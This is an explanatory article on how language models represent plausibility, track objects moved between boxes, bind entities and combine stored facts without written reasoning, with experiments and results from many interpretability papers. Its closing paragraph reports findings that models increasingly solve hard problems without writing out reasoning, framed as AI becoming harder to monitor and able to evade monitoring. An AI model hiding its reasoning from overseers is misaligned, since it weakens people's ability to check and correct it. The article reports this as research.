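To see whether models reflect such disagreement, Lepori and colleagues reduced each sentence to three numbers, its totals along the directions for probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict what share of people would choose each category. Each prediction was for a sentence that the regression had not been fitted to. The examples below are from a study in which adults only had to say whether an event was possible, and the predictions use hidden states and probabilities from Gemma-2-9B:

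| Someone is about to… | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Probability barely distinguished five hours from five years, presumably because the sentences are almost identical. The directions put the three durations in the right order, although they overestimated how many people would think five years possible. Across three datasets, the directions generally predicted the human answers better than probability, principal components or random directions did. Probability was at a disadvantage because it provides only one number per sentence, but principal components and random directions also provided three.

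The researchers also compared the directions with people's ratings of other properties. Totals along the probable–improbable direction correlated well with how likely people thought an event was, and only weakly with the other properties. The impossible–inconceivable direction correlated with how easy a sentence was to picture. We can at least try to imagine an impossible event, such as a drink being chilled by fire. The improbable–impossible direction correlated with several properties, including whether a sentence made sense and how grammatical it was, so it is less clear what this direction represents.

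### Pushing a model towards the impossible

A model could contain these directions without using them. As a first check, Lepori and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B complete 30 short openings while adding five times a modal difference vector to every token's hidden state at the chosen layer. This pushed the models away from probable events and towards one of the other categories.

Gemma's unaltered completions of "Someone fed the child with a" included "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When the researchers pushed the model towards impossible events, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake", and when they pushed it towards inconceivable ones, it produced "smile" and "good thing". The method didn't always work. When they pushed Llama towards inconceivable events, it still produced "bat" and "club" after "Someone hit the ball with a".

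The researchers then measured how improbable the new completions were under the same model without the intervention. On average, pushes towards improbable events produced the least surprising text of the three, and pushes towards inconceivable events produced the most surprising. This is the expected order, but almost any large disturbance makes a model's output stranger, and the researchers compared the results with undisturbed runs, not with pushes of equal size in random directions. The vectors might also differ in length, so the push towards inconceivable events could simply have been the strongest. The completions themselves are better evidence that the directions affect the kind of event a model describes, but there were few of them, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

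### From a plausible event to a consequence

All these experiments used single sentences. By itself, "Peter's town was damaged" is about as plausible as "Maria's town was damaged". The inference depends on how the plausibility of each sentence changes when it follows a story in which the hurricane hits one of the towns.

Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), a set of tests from 2024, varies the context in which a sentence appears. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target fits only one of the contexts. For example, the contexts might be "Maria is helping Peter board up his windows" and "Maria is hindering Peter from boarding up his windows", with the targets "Peter will finish sooner" and "Peter will finish later". If a model assigns a higher probability to "Peter will finish sooner" after the first context than after the second, the frequency of the words in the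 target can't be the reason, because the target is the same both times. Unusual words in the contexts could still affect the result.

The tests contain 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge, ranging from social interactions to spatial relations such as left and right. The researchers evaluated 20 openly available models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights and collected 12,480 human responses for comparison. All the models did worse than people, and their results varied widely between areas. Today's largest models have more than a trillion weights and would probably do better, but we can't estimate by how much from the 2024 scores.

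Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't show how a model gets from the context to the target, and the modal difference vectors don't either. The vectors show that a model's hidden states reflect how plausible an event is by the time the model reaches the full stop, but not which attention heads and MLP layers produced that information, or what facts about ice and fire they used. Plausibility can also cause errors, for instance when a model accepts a familiar conclusion that the premises don't support.

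In the hurricane story, "The town is intact" describes an ordinary situation until the storm arrives. To judge the sentence correctly after that, a model has to update its representation of the right town, which it can't identify from general knowledge of hurricanes.

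## Keeping track of objects moved between boxes

To study how models connect an event to the right thing and update that thing's state, researchers usually use simpler events than a hurricane, such as someone moving a key from one box to another. They can then work out the correct state after every sentence.

### Situations in hidden states

Suppose a chest contains only a key, and you pick up the key. The chest is now empty, although no sentence states this. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such unstated facts in the hidden states of two models, BART and T5. In one experiment, each text described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to read each beaker's current contents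 from the hidden states of the words that first described it.

The probe got about 75% of the beakers exactly right. The researchers also ran an intervention with two texts, one describing the first beaker being drained and the other describing the second being drained. They took the hidden states from the first text and replaced those for the second beaker with the ones from the second text. If hidden states describe the situation, the model should now treat both beakers as empty. With the mixed hidden states, 75% of the instructions T5 wrote next made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

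Li and colleagues concluded that models can learn approximate representations of situations from text alone. However, Kim and Schuster (2023) re-analysed the beaker results in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* and found that the probe rarely had to follow a change. In 62.7% of cases the beaker still had its initial contents. In many others it ended up empty, which a word like "drain" is enough to indicate. These two easy kinds made up 87.6% of all cases. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on them and 3.1% of the time on the rest. The intervention remains good evidence that the models use these hidden states, but it involved only drained beakers.

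BART and T5 read the whole input in both directions before they write anything, so their hidden states for a beaker's first description can reflect a later instruction. Most current models pass information only forwards. Their hidden states for the first mention of Peter's town can't change when the text later mentions the hurricane, so any update has to appear at a later token.

### The box task

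Kim and Schuster designed a task without the shortcuts in the beaker texts. Here is a shortened example:

> The map is in Box 0, the spoon is in Box 1, the candle and the rope are in Box 2. Put the bell into Box 1. Remove the rope from Box 2. Move the map in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The correct continuation names the spoon, the bell and the map, in any order. The contents change as follows:

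| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the description | map | spoon | candle, rope |
| "put" | map | spoon, bell | candle, rope |
| "remove" | map | spoon, bell | candle |
| "move" | nothing | spoon, bell, map | candle |

The full task has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and up to twelve operations. No operation empties a box regardless of its contents, and nothing about an object, such as a spoon, suggests which box it is in. If no operation affects the box being asked about, a model can copy the initial description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) and other studies report those cases separately.

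Kim and Schuster tested several models without fine-tuning them on the task. Only GPT-3.5, whose training data included a lot of computer code, consistently did better than guessing among the objects mentioned with the box. GPT-3.5 still gave a box's exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to that box. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the initial contents.

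### Binding an object to its box

Before a model can update a box, it has to connect the box with the right objects. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with texts such as "Peter lives in the capital city of France. Maria lives in the capital city of Thailand." They proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a binding ID. For the country in pair k,

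hidden state ≈ f(country) + b(k)

The first term depends only on the country, and the second is a tag that depends only on the pair. The hidden state of each name has the same form, with its own version of the tag. To answer where Maria lives, the model selects the country whose tag matches hers.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. The researchers estimated the difference b(1) − b(0) by averaging over 500 samples, added it to the hidden states of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now put Peter in Thailand. When they also swapped the names' tags, accuracy returned to at least 97%, so the first swap can't simply have damaged the model. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

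The tags are fairly general. Tags estimated from texts about coloured shapes still gave 71% accuracy on texts with three people and three countries, where guessing would give 33%. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things differently.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the attention heads involved in a version of the box task in which the contents never change. After "The spoon is in Box F" and similar statements about six other boxes, the text ends "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, the information passes through four groups of heads:

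1. At the first "F", heads in the early layers collect information from the statement about the spoon.
2. At the "F" in the question, heads in the middle layers attend to the first "F" and pick up the position of the object among the statements.
3. At the final "the", other heads copy this position from the "F" in the question.
4. In later layers, still at the final "the", the last group uses the position to find the word "spoon" and raises its probability as the next word.

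For most of this process, the model passes along the answer's position, and it retrieves the answer itself only in the last step. The researchers confirmed this by copying in the position information from a text with different boxes and objects. The model then named the object at that position in the original text.

The four groups contain 72 heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages, the model's accuracy stayed at 66%, whereas keeping random sets of 72 heads instead gave zero accuracy. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy to 82%, and the same heads alone then reached 72% or 73%. This suggests that the extra training mostly improved an existing mechanism.

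*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten binding tasks, reports that position works well for finding things mentioned near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, models also use two other signals, one that finds the answer through the word paired with it and one that points to the answer directly.

### Updating along the way or collecting at the end

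These studies of binding did not examine changes, such as an object being moved to another box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle them, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, which had extra training on code. The paper compares two hypotheses. A model might update a record of all the boxes as it reads, or it might keep no such record and collect the relevant information only when the question names a box.

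Under the first hypothesis, the hidden state at the final "the" should show where every object is, whichever box the question is about, while under the second it should show only what that box contains. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object, and another to predict whether each object was in the box the question was about. They then measured the probes' accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text.

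The probes for all the boxes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while those for the box in question reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set of probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the hidden state contained some information about the objects in other boxes, but not about which box each one was in.

The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the objects in a text are not in the box in question. If a text mentions ten objects and the box holds two (invented numbers), a probe that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. Two other measures, recall and precision, avoid this problem. Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision is the share of the objects it reports that really are there. Tang and colleagues report both for three places in the text:

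| Where the probe reads the box's contents | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first row shows that the probe could hardly recover a box's contents at the operations that changed them. This is evidence against the possibility that the model keeps a separate record for each box at its latest mention, which a probe at the final "the" would miss. The contents become much easier to recover only at the end, which supports the second hypothesis. Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the results count against a simple running record but don't rule out other kinds.

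CodeLlama-13B is also a poor tracker. Even when the researchers left out empty boxes, it gave the exact contents at most 28.5% of the time, and only 2.4% of the time after seven changes. A model that tracked boxes well might keep a better record. With two worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was much more accurate, at 91.5% after one change and 55.3% after seven. Probing it gave the same overall result, although the researchers ran the probes without the examples, which lowered the model's accuracy.

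### Combining changes across layers

A model that starts work only at the final "the" could still process the changes in order across its layers. For Box 1 in the example, early layers would then represent the spoon alone, later ones the spoon and the bell, and the last ones all three objects. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read these earlier states of the box. The probes could read them in about the same layers as the final state, rather than in earlier layers, but less accurately. We would expect this if the model collected all the relevant objects in parallel and the probes picked up the overlap between the states.

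Transformers can combine changes across layers if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models on sequences of reorderings, such as "swap the first and second items, then swap the second and third". *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) describes some of the methods these models learned as resembling an associative scan, which merges neighbouring changes into single larger ones, then merges the results in the same way. Eight changes become four, then two, then one, so three rounds are enough.

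Tang and colleagues suggest that the models differ because operations in the box task name the objects. "Put the bell into Box 1" contains part of the answer, which a model can find by looking for objects mentioned with Box 1. An instruction to swap the first and second items names neither item, so the answer depends on everything that came before. The small networks trained on Mess3 also kept a running belief state, but they were trained only on sequences in which this helped.

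### Adding and removing objects

When someone puts a bell into Box 1, CodeLlama-13B finds the bell in much the same way as it finds the spoon that was there from the start. Tang and colleagues traced a circuit for each kind of object and found the same four groups of heads in both. The two circuits shared many heads at the final "the" but few at the earlier steps. Still, the heads that first connect an object with its box number could largely replace their counterparts in the other circuit. The model also used the same directions in the residual stream to carry the positions of both kinds of object.

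This explains how the model finds one object, but not how it lists everything in a box. In texts with a single "put", the first object it named was correct 91% of the time, but it gave the complete list only 19% of the time. It usually listed only the original objects or only the added ones.

Removal works differently, because the model has to avoid naming an object that the text connects with the box. The researchers compared the model's scores for objects with and without a "remove" sentence in the text. The sentence raised the scores of most objects but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. The removed object also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a different box.

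This suggests that the model suppresses a removed object everywhere. Each object exists only once in the original task, so the model still answers correctly, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

The researchers then looked for the source of the suppression. In "Remove the rope from Box 2", probes could detect the removal both at "rope" and at "2". To see which of these the model used, the researchers erased the information from one hidden state at a time. For a single direction u of length 1, erasing means replacing the hidden state h with

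h′ = h − (h · u) u

which leaves everything except the part of h along u. When they did this at the object's name in an early layer, the model often named the removed object again and still named the others. Erasing the information at the box number had no such effect, although the probes had read the removal more accurately there.

Because "rope" comes before "Box 2" in the sentence, its hidden state can record that someone is removing the rope, but not from which box. A tag on "rope" would therefore apply to every box. The information at "2" would have been more useful, but the model doesn't seem to use it.

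Tang and colleagues treat "move" as a combination of the other two operations, with a removal tag on the object, such as a map, and a signal at its new box that it is now there. But if the tag lowers the map's score for every box, it should also lower it for the new one. Presumably the signal at the new box outweighs the tag. The researchers found no circuit for removal, so although we know where the tag is, we don't know how later layers use it to lower the score.

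### Failures that the tag predicts

If removal applies to all boxes, a model should make mistakes in situations that the original task never includes. The researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object. Where it did, they erased the tag in a single layer and checked whether the object came back:

| Situation | Left out by CodeLlama-13B | Restored | Left out by Llama-3.1-70B | Restored |
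|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The first situation is odd, and a reader might also wonder whether the hat was really in Box 3. The second is ordinary, but CodeLlama-13B still left out the remaining pill more than half the time. These errors are better evidence for the mechanism than the original scores were, because the researchers predicted them from the mechanism and could reverse many of them by erasing the tag.

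The repair was least successful for CodeLlama-13B when someone put the peach back. The right answer then depends on the peach being returned after it was removed, and erasing a tag doesn't supply that order. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake, so its 50% in the last row is based on a handful of texts. It is also an older model, and the researchers had both models answer without writing out their reasoning. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, and Tang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps because the model then has to track tags over shorter stretches of text.

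A model could make a similar error with the hurricane story. Suppose Peter's town and Maria's town each have a bridge, and the storm destroys the one in Peter's town. A model that linked the destruction to the word "bridge" rather than to a particular bridge might treat the one in Maria's town as destroyed too.

### Tracking objects in stories

The box task reads more like a puzzle than a story, and people would probably want pen and paper for it. In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron published a study comparing models with 48 people on short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, a woman puts a key into a basket, finds a photo there, and moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The question is where the key or the photo is now.

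When people had to write the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they were given. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level, including one that the researchers hadn't given to people because it seemed too hard. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a model's attention heads can access any earlier word.

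The researchers also tested smaller models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two continuations, such as the woman taking the key from the box or from the bag. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 54% with 70 million weights to 90% with 12 billion. A model with 410 million, far smaller than those that had succeeded at the box task, was already as accurate as people. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "gallel", or with unlikely objects such as a volcano, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models can't have relied on where such objects usually are.

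Some of the stories may still be easier than they look. In the published examples with one object, and in some with several, the wrong continuation mentions a place that hasn't appeared in the story, so a model could do well just by preferring familiar words. In at least one other example with several objects, both continuations use only places from the story, so this preference wouldn't help. The study measured only outputs, so we don't know whether the models used the heads and tags that researchers found in the box task. The stories also never remove an object from the scene altogether, which was the hardest operation to explain.

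### How this ability develops during training

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, June 2026) tracked how such abilities develop during training. It used stories like one in which David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. A reader should be able to say where the wine is, who moved it, and that David will expect to find it in the garage.

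The researchers tested saved versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia models. OLMo 2 13B generally learned to identify where the object was at the start and end of the story before it learned to identify where someone like David would think it was, and it remained more accurate at the first task. We would expect this order if the second ability depends on the first.

But the model did not consistently track who did what in the story. It correctly identified who had moved the object, but it also favoured that character as the one who had put it in its first location. It also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although she had moved the wine herself.

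### Answers that the text does not name

In the box task and the stories, the answer is always a word in the text, such as "spoon", which the last group of heads can find and copy. The story about Peter's town contains no mention of damage, so these heads would have nothing to copy.

An empty box is more like the hurricane case, since "nothing" doesn't appear in the text either. CodeLlama-13B often failed to recognise empty boxes, but the prompt ended in "contains the", and "nothing" would be ungrammatical after that. Tang and colleagues therefore left empty boxes out of most of their experiments.

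Even inferring that a box is empty requires only the facts in the text and the meaning of "remove." Binding could connect the hurricane with Peter's town, but the inference also requires information about what hurricanes do to towns, which has to come from the model's weights.

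## Combining two or more stored facts in one answer

Suppose a model has learned from one text that Peter lives in Galveston, and from another that Galveston is on a low island. A user tells it that a hurricane hit the town where Peter lives and asks whether the town flooded. The prompt doesn't name the town, so the model has to connect Peter to Galveston, and Galveston to the island. Researchers call this a two-step (or two-hop) question. Peter is its subject, and Galveston, the unstated item that links the two facts, is its bridge entity.

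We can write each fact as a relation that leads from one item to the next:

lives_in(Peter) = Galveston

lies_on(Galveston) = low island

The answer is then lies_on(lives_in(Peter)). Longer questions apply further relations to the result, and each one adds another bridge.

If a model writes "Peter lives in Galveston" before it answers, the bridge is already in the text and the model has only one step left. Most of the experiments below therefore make the model answer immediately, so that it has to combine the facts in its hidden states.

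### One step after another

In the simplest account, early layers find the bridge and later layers use it to find the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis.

Models often know both facts but fail to combine them, and the order of their layers may explain why. An MLP layer can supply a fact about Galveston only if the hidden state already represents Galveston when it reaches that layer. Suppose a model stores the fact that Galveston is on an island in layer 10 but doesn't connect Peter to Galveston until layer 15 (invented numbers). The hidden state has then already passed the layer it needed. In 2024, Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave models another chance to use the layers in between. The models then answered more multi-step questions correctly.

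*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, provides the best-known evidence for a real middle step. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the output, discarded the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

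In the resulting diagram, the features for Dallas activate the features for Texas. The features for "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin".

The diagram describes the copy, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the features for naming a capital weakened, but the Texas features stayed about the same.

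The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

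Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the model's answer didn't depend entirely on Texas. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that a model can use a bridge, but not how often it does.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

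Liu and colleagues tested the sequential account on longer questions. They gave two older models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Llama 3 8B, questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with up to four steps that also lists the intermediate facts. When Llama 3 8B knew each fact a question required, it correctly answered 59% of two-step questions and 41% of those with three or four steps. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 44% for two steps to 27% for three and 19% for four.

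The researchers used the Patchscopes method to see what the models recalled on the way to a correct answer. They wrote a separate prompt that listed a few names with short descriptions, such as Syria and Samsung, and ended with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's hidden state with one from the original question, then let the model continue the text. If the model then described Galveston, the hidden state presumably contained information about it. Unlike a probe, this method requires no training.

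The researchers recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each item in this way. They looked at two places in the question: the last token of the subject's name, where the sequential account expects the bridge to form, and the last token of the whole question, where the model produces its answer. For Llama 3 8B, they found:

| Steps in the question | First bridge readable at the subject (average layer) | Final answer readable at the last token (average layer) | Questions in which the answer came first |
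|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% |

On four-step questions, the answer became readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge, on average. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It is hard to reconcile with the sequential account because attention can only use information that earlier layers have produced. If the answer appears at the last token in layer 4 and the bridge doesn't form at the subject until layer 6, the model can't have derived the answer from that bridge. At the last token, the answer appeared first on average, followed by the third, second and first bridges, which is the reverse of the order the sequential account predicts.

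For two-step questions, the answer didn't come before the bridge on average, so these results don't contradict the Dallas example, but the answer did come first in more than a third of individual questions. These percentages cover only questions in which both the first bridge and the answer were readable. Of the 275 four-step questions that Llama 3 8B got right, 116 met that condition. In GPT-J, the bridge came first on average at every length.

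### Is the early answer only noise?

Patchscopes is unreliable in early layers because the hidden states there give the model little context. The model may just name a common country or city, which could be right by chance.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove such accidents by measuring how similar each continuation was to the original question and discarding the least similar 90%. When they ranked continuations across the whole dataset, the answer to four-step questions still appeared slightly before the bridge in Llama 3 8B, at layer 5.76 versus 5.93. When they ranked them separately for each question, the answer appeared at layer 5.10 and the bridge at 5.88.

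The filters make pure noise less likely but don't rule out informed guessing. If a question asks for a continent, a model that guesses "Europe" from the wording alone will often be right, and its continuation may well resemble the question. A stricter test would compare how often equally common wrong answers appear in the same layers.

### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues propose that models don't follow a single chain. Instead, the early MLP layers recall many possibly relevant items at several tokens, including items from later steps of the question. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the information that bears on the answer. A step-by-step route may still be the most likely one, but it competes with others. For a two-step question, their formula is roughly

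P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(bridge | subject) × P(answer | bridge) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct)

where P(chain) and P(direct) are the probabilities that the model takes the step-by-step route or recalls the answer directly. The full formula has another term for all other routes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, P(chain) is 0.7, P(direct) is 0.3, each step of the chain succeeds 80% of the time, and direct recall succeeds half the time. With two steps, the chain contributes 0.7 × 0.8² ≈ 0.45 and direct recall contributes 0.15, a quarter of the total. With four steps, the chain contributes 0.7 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.29, so direct recall's share rises to about a third. This would explain why early answers are more common in longer questions, provided that direct recall doesn't become less reliable at the same rate.

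To test whether the early answer affects the model's output, the researchers ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the subject. They copied hidden states from the noisy run into the normal one, one position at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, changing the early-layer states at the last few tokens had more effect than changing the states at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, changes at the last tokens had much less effect than changes at the subject.

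This result is awkward for the theory. The average inversion appeared only in Llama 3 8B, so the model with the clearest early answers seemed to depend on them less. Liu and colleagues suggest that early recall works like an intuition, which biases the final choice more when a model is weak or a question is long. Evidence for the selection stage is more consistent. The answer became much easier to read at the last token in deep layers, and disturbing attention there reduced the probability of the right answer, with a larger drop when the question had more steps.

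Failures also fit this account. When a model knew all the single facts but got the full question wrong, items from later steps were harder to read in the early layers, and the answer often didn't stand out in the deep layers. Similar failures could occur if the model retrieved the bridge late, as in the sequential account. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models retrieved the right bridge but their higher layers often didn't use it.

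Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, studied the layers at which answers become readable in a wider range of tasks. They trained probes to identify the correct option in multiple-choice questions from the hidden state just before the model answers. On two tests that mainly require recall, the probes became more accurate through the middle and late layers of all three models. On tests of logic and mathematics, two of the models gave probe accuracy close to that of always choosing the most common option. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy was 11 percentage points above that baseline on the mathematics test, compared with 69 points on one of the recall tests.

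This suggests that models often have a recalled answer before they start writing, while answers that take more working out are harder to find. But Wang and colleagues ran no interventions, and their tests don't isolate questions with a bridge entity, so the results don't show whether models chain facts together or rely on broad recall.

### Shortcuts between subject and answer

A correct answer doesn't show that a model combined two facts. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To combine the facts, it would have to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer correctly without recalling 1984, because many texts mention Johansson together with the United States, and the United States is a likely guess for any question about a host country.

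To prevent such shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). The Dallas question is a poor test of whether a model needs the bridge because Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so the swap to California is more informative than the correct answer.

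Another sign of a shortcut is that a model answers the full question without having stored one of the facts the answer depends on. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers had removed the first fact. In their account, the models recalled the answers directly.

Testing models on invented facts is another safeguard, because no earlier text can link the subject of those facts to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they had already learned.

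### Direct links that no text contains

A model can also form a direct link between a subject and an answer that never occurred together, but it does not always do so. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts that led from a to b and from b to c. The transformers failed when tested on the step from a to c, which the training data never included.

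To find out why, the researchers took the network's hidden state just before it answered b to a question about a, and put that state in place of b in a question about b. If the network represented b the same way in both roles, it should have given c, the answer to the second question, but it didn't. Training had never required the network to connect b as an answer with b as part of a question.

The researchers fixed this by adding sequences in which b leads to b, which they call an identity bridge. The networks could then answer two-step questions they had not been trained on. When the researchers kept only some of these sequences, accuracy closely followed the share they kept. Large models may learn something similar from ordinary text, because writers often repeat names.

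But the networks didn't necessarily find b on the way to c. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer network that gives each input token a row of scores and adds the rows together. Here is an invented example:

| Input | Galveston | Aspen | island | mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lives in | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| lies on or in | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

For "Peter lives in", the scores add up to 5 for Galveston, 2 for Aspen, −1 for the island and −2 for the mountains, so the network outputs "Galveston". To find what Peter's town lies on or in, we add all three rows, which gives scores of 1, −2, 3 and 2 in the same order, so the network outputs "island" without looking up Galveston. The relations select the kind of answer, and the 1 in Peter's row puts the island ahead of the mountains.

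That 1 arises because training shares patterns between rows. The identity bridge trains the network to favour "Galveston" after the input "Galveston", and the fact about the town's location trains it to favour "island" after the same input. Training tends towards weights that fit the data with few independent patterns, so the network reuses this combination for Peter, whose row must also favour "Galveston". Peter's row therefore comes to favour "island" too. Without the identity bridge, Galveston's row is not trained to favour both, and Peter's row contains little information about the right answer.

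The proof covers only the simplified network, in a task where each subject has one bridge. When each subject had several bridges, accuracy on unseen combinations fell in the simplified network, a standard GPT-2, and networks with the more modern designs of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. The similar decline suggests that the larger networks relied on similar direct links, but different mechanisms could also become less accurate as a task gets harder. In fine-tuned large models, correct two-step answers consistently correlated with a link from subject to answer, but this doesn't prove that the link caused them.

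If large models form such links, excluding subjects and answers that appeared together in training isn't enough to show that a model used a bridge. Intervening on the bridge is a better test. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California shouldn't have produced "Sacramento". But strongly activating California could make the model use a route that normally contributes little, so the swap doesn't measure how much of the model's usual preference for "Austin" comes from Texas.

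The arrangement of the training text also matters. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) found in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* that models answered multi-step questions better after training on related articles placed together in one training sequence, although these models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering.

### Longer questions and newer models

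Models combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, the same models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps.

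One possible reason is that attention heads in many layers can look up a fact in the prompt, whereas a stored fact may be available only in certain layers, which would fit the sequential account. Stored knowledge can still help when the facts are in the prompt. On six-step questions with invented names, two of the three models did no better than guessing, and the third, Kimi, scored 29%. With real names, the models could use both the prompt and their stored knowledge, and they scored between 36% and 71%.

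Even with the facts in the prompt, the ability to combine them seems to emerge late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, then asked when one of these other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models were almost perfect at recalling a single fact from the short prompt, so the difficulty was in combining the facts.

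More capable models are also better at combining stored facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, or written reasoning.) Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

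The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that by late 2026, models could solve much harder problems than before without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

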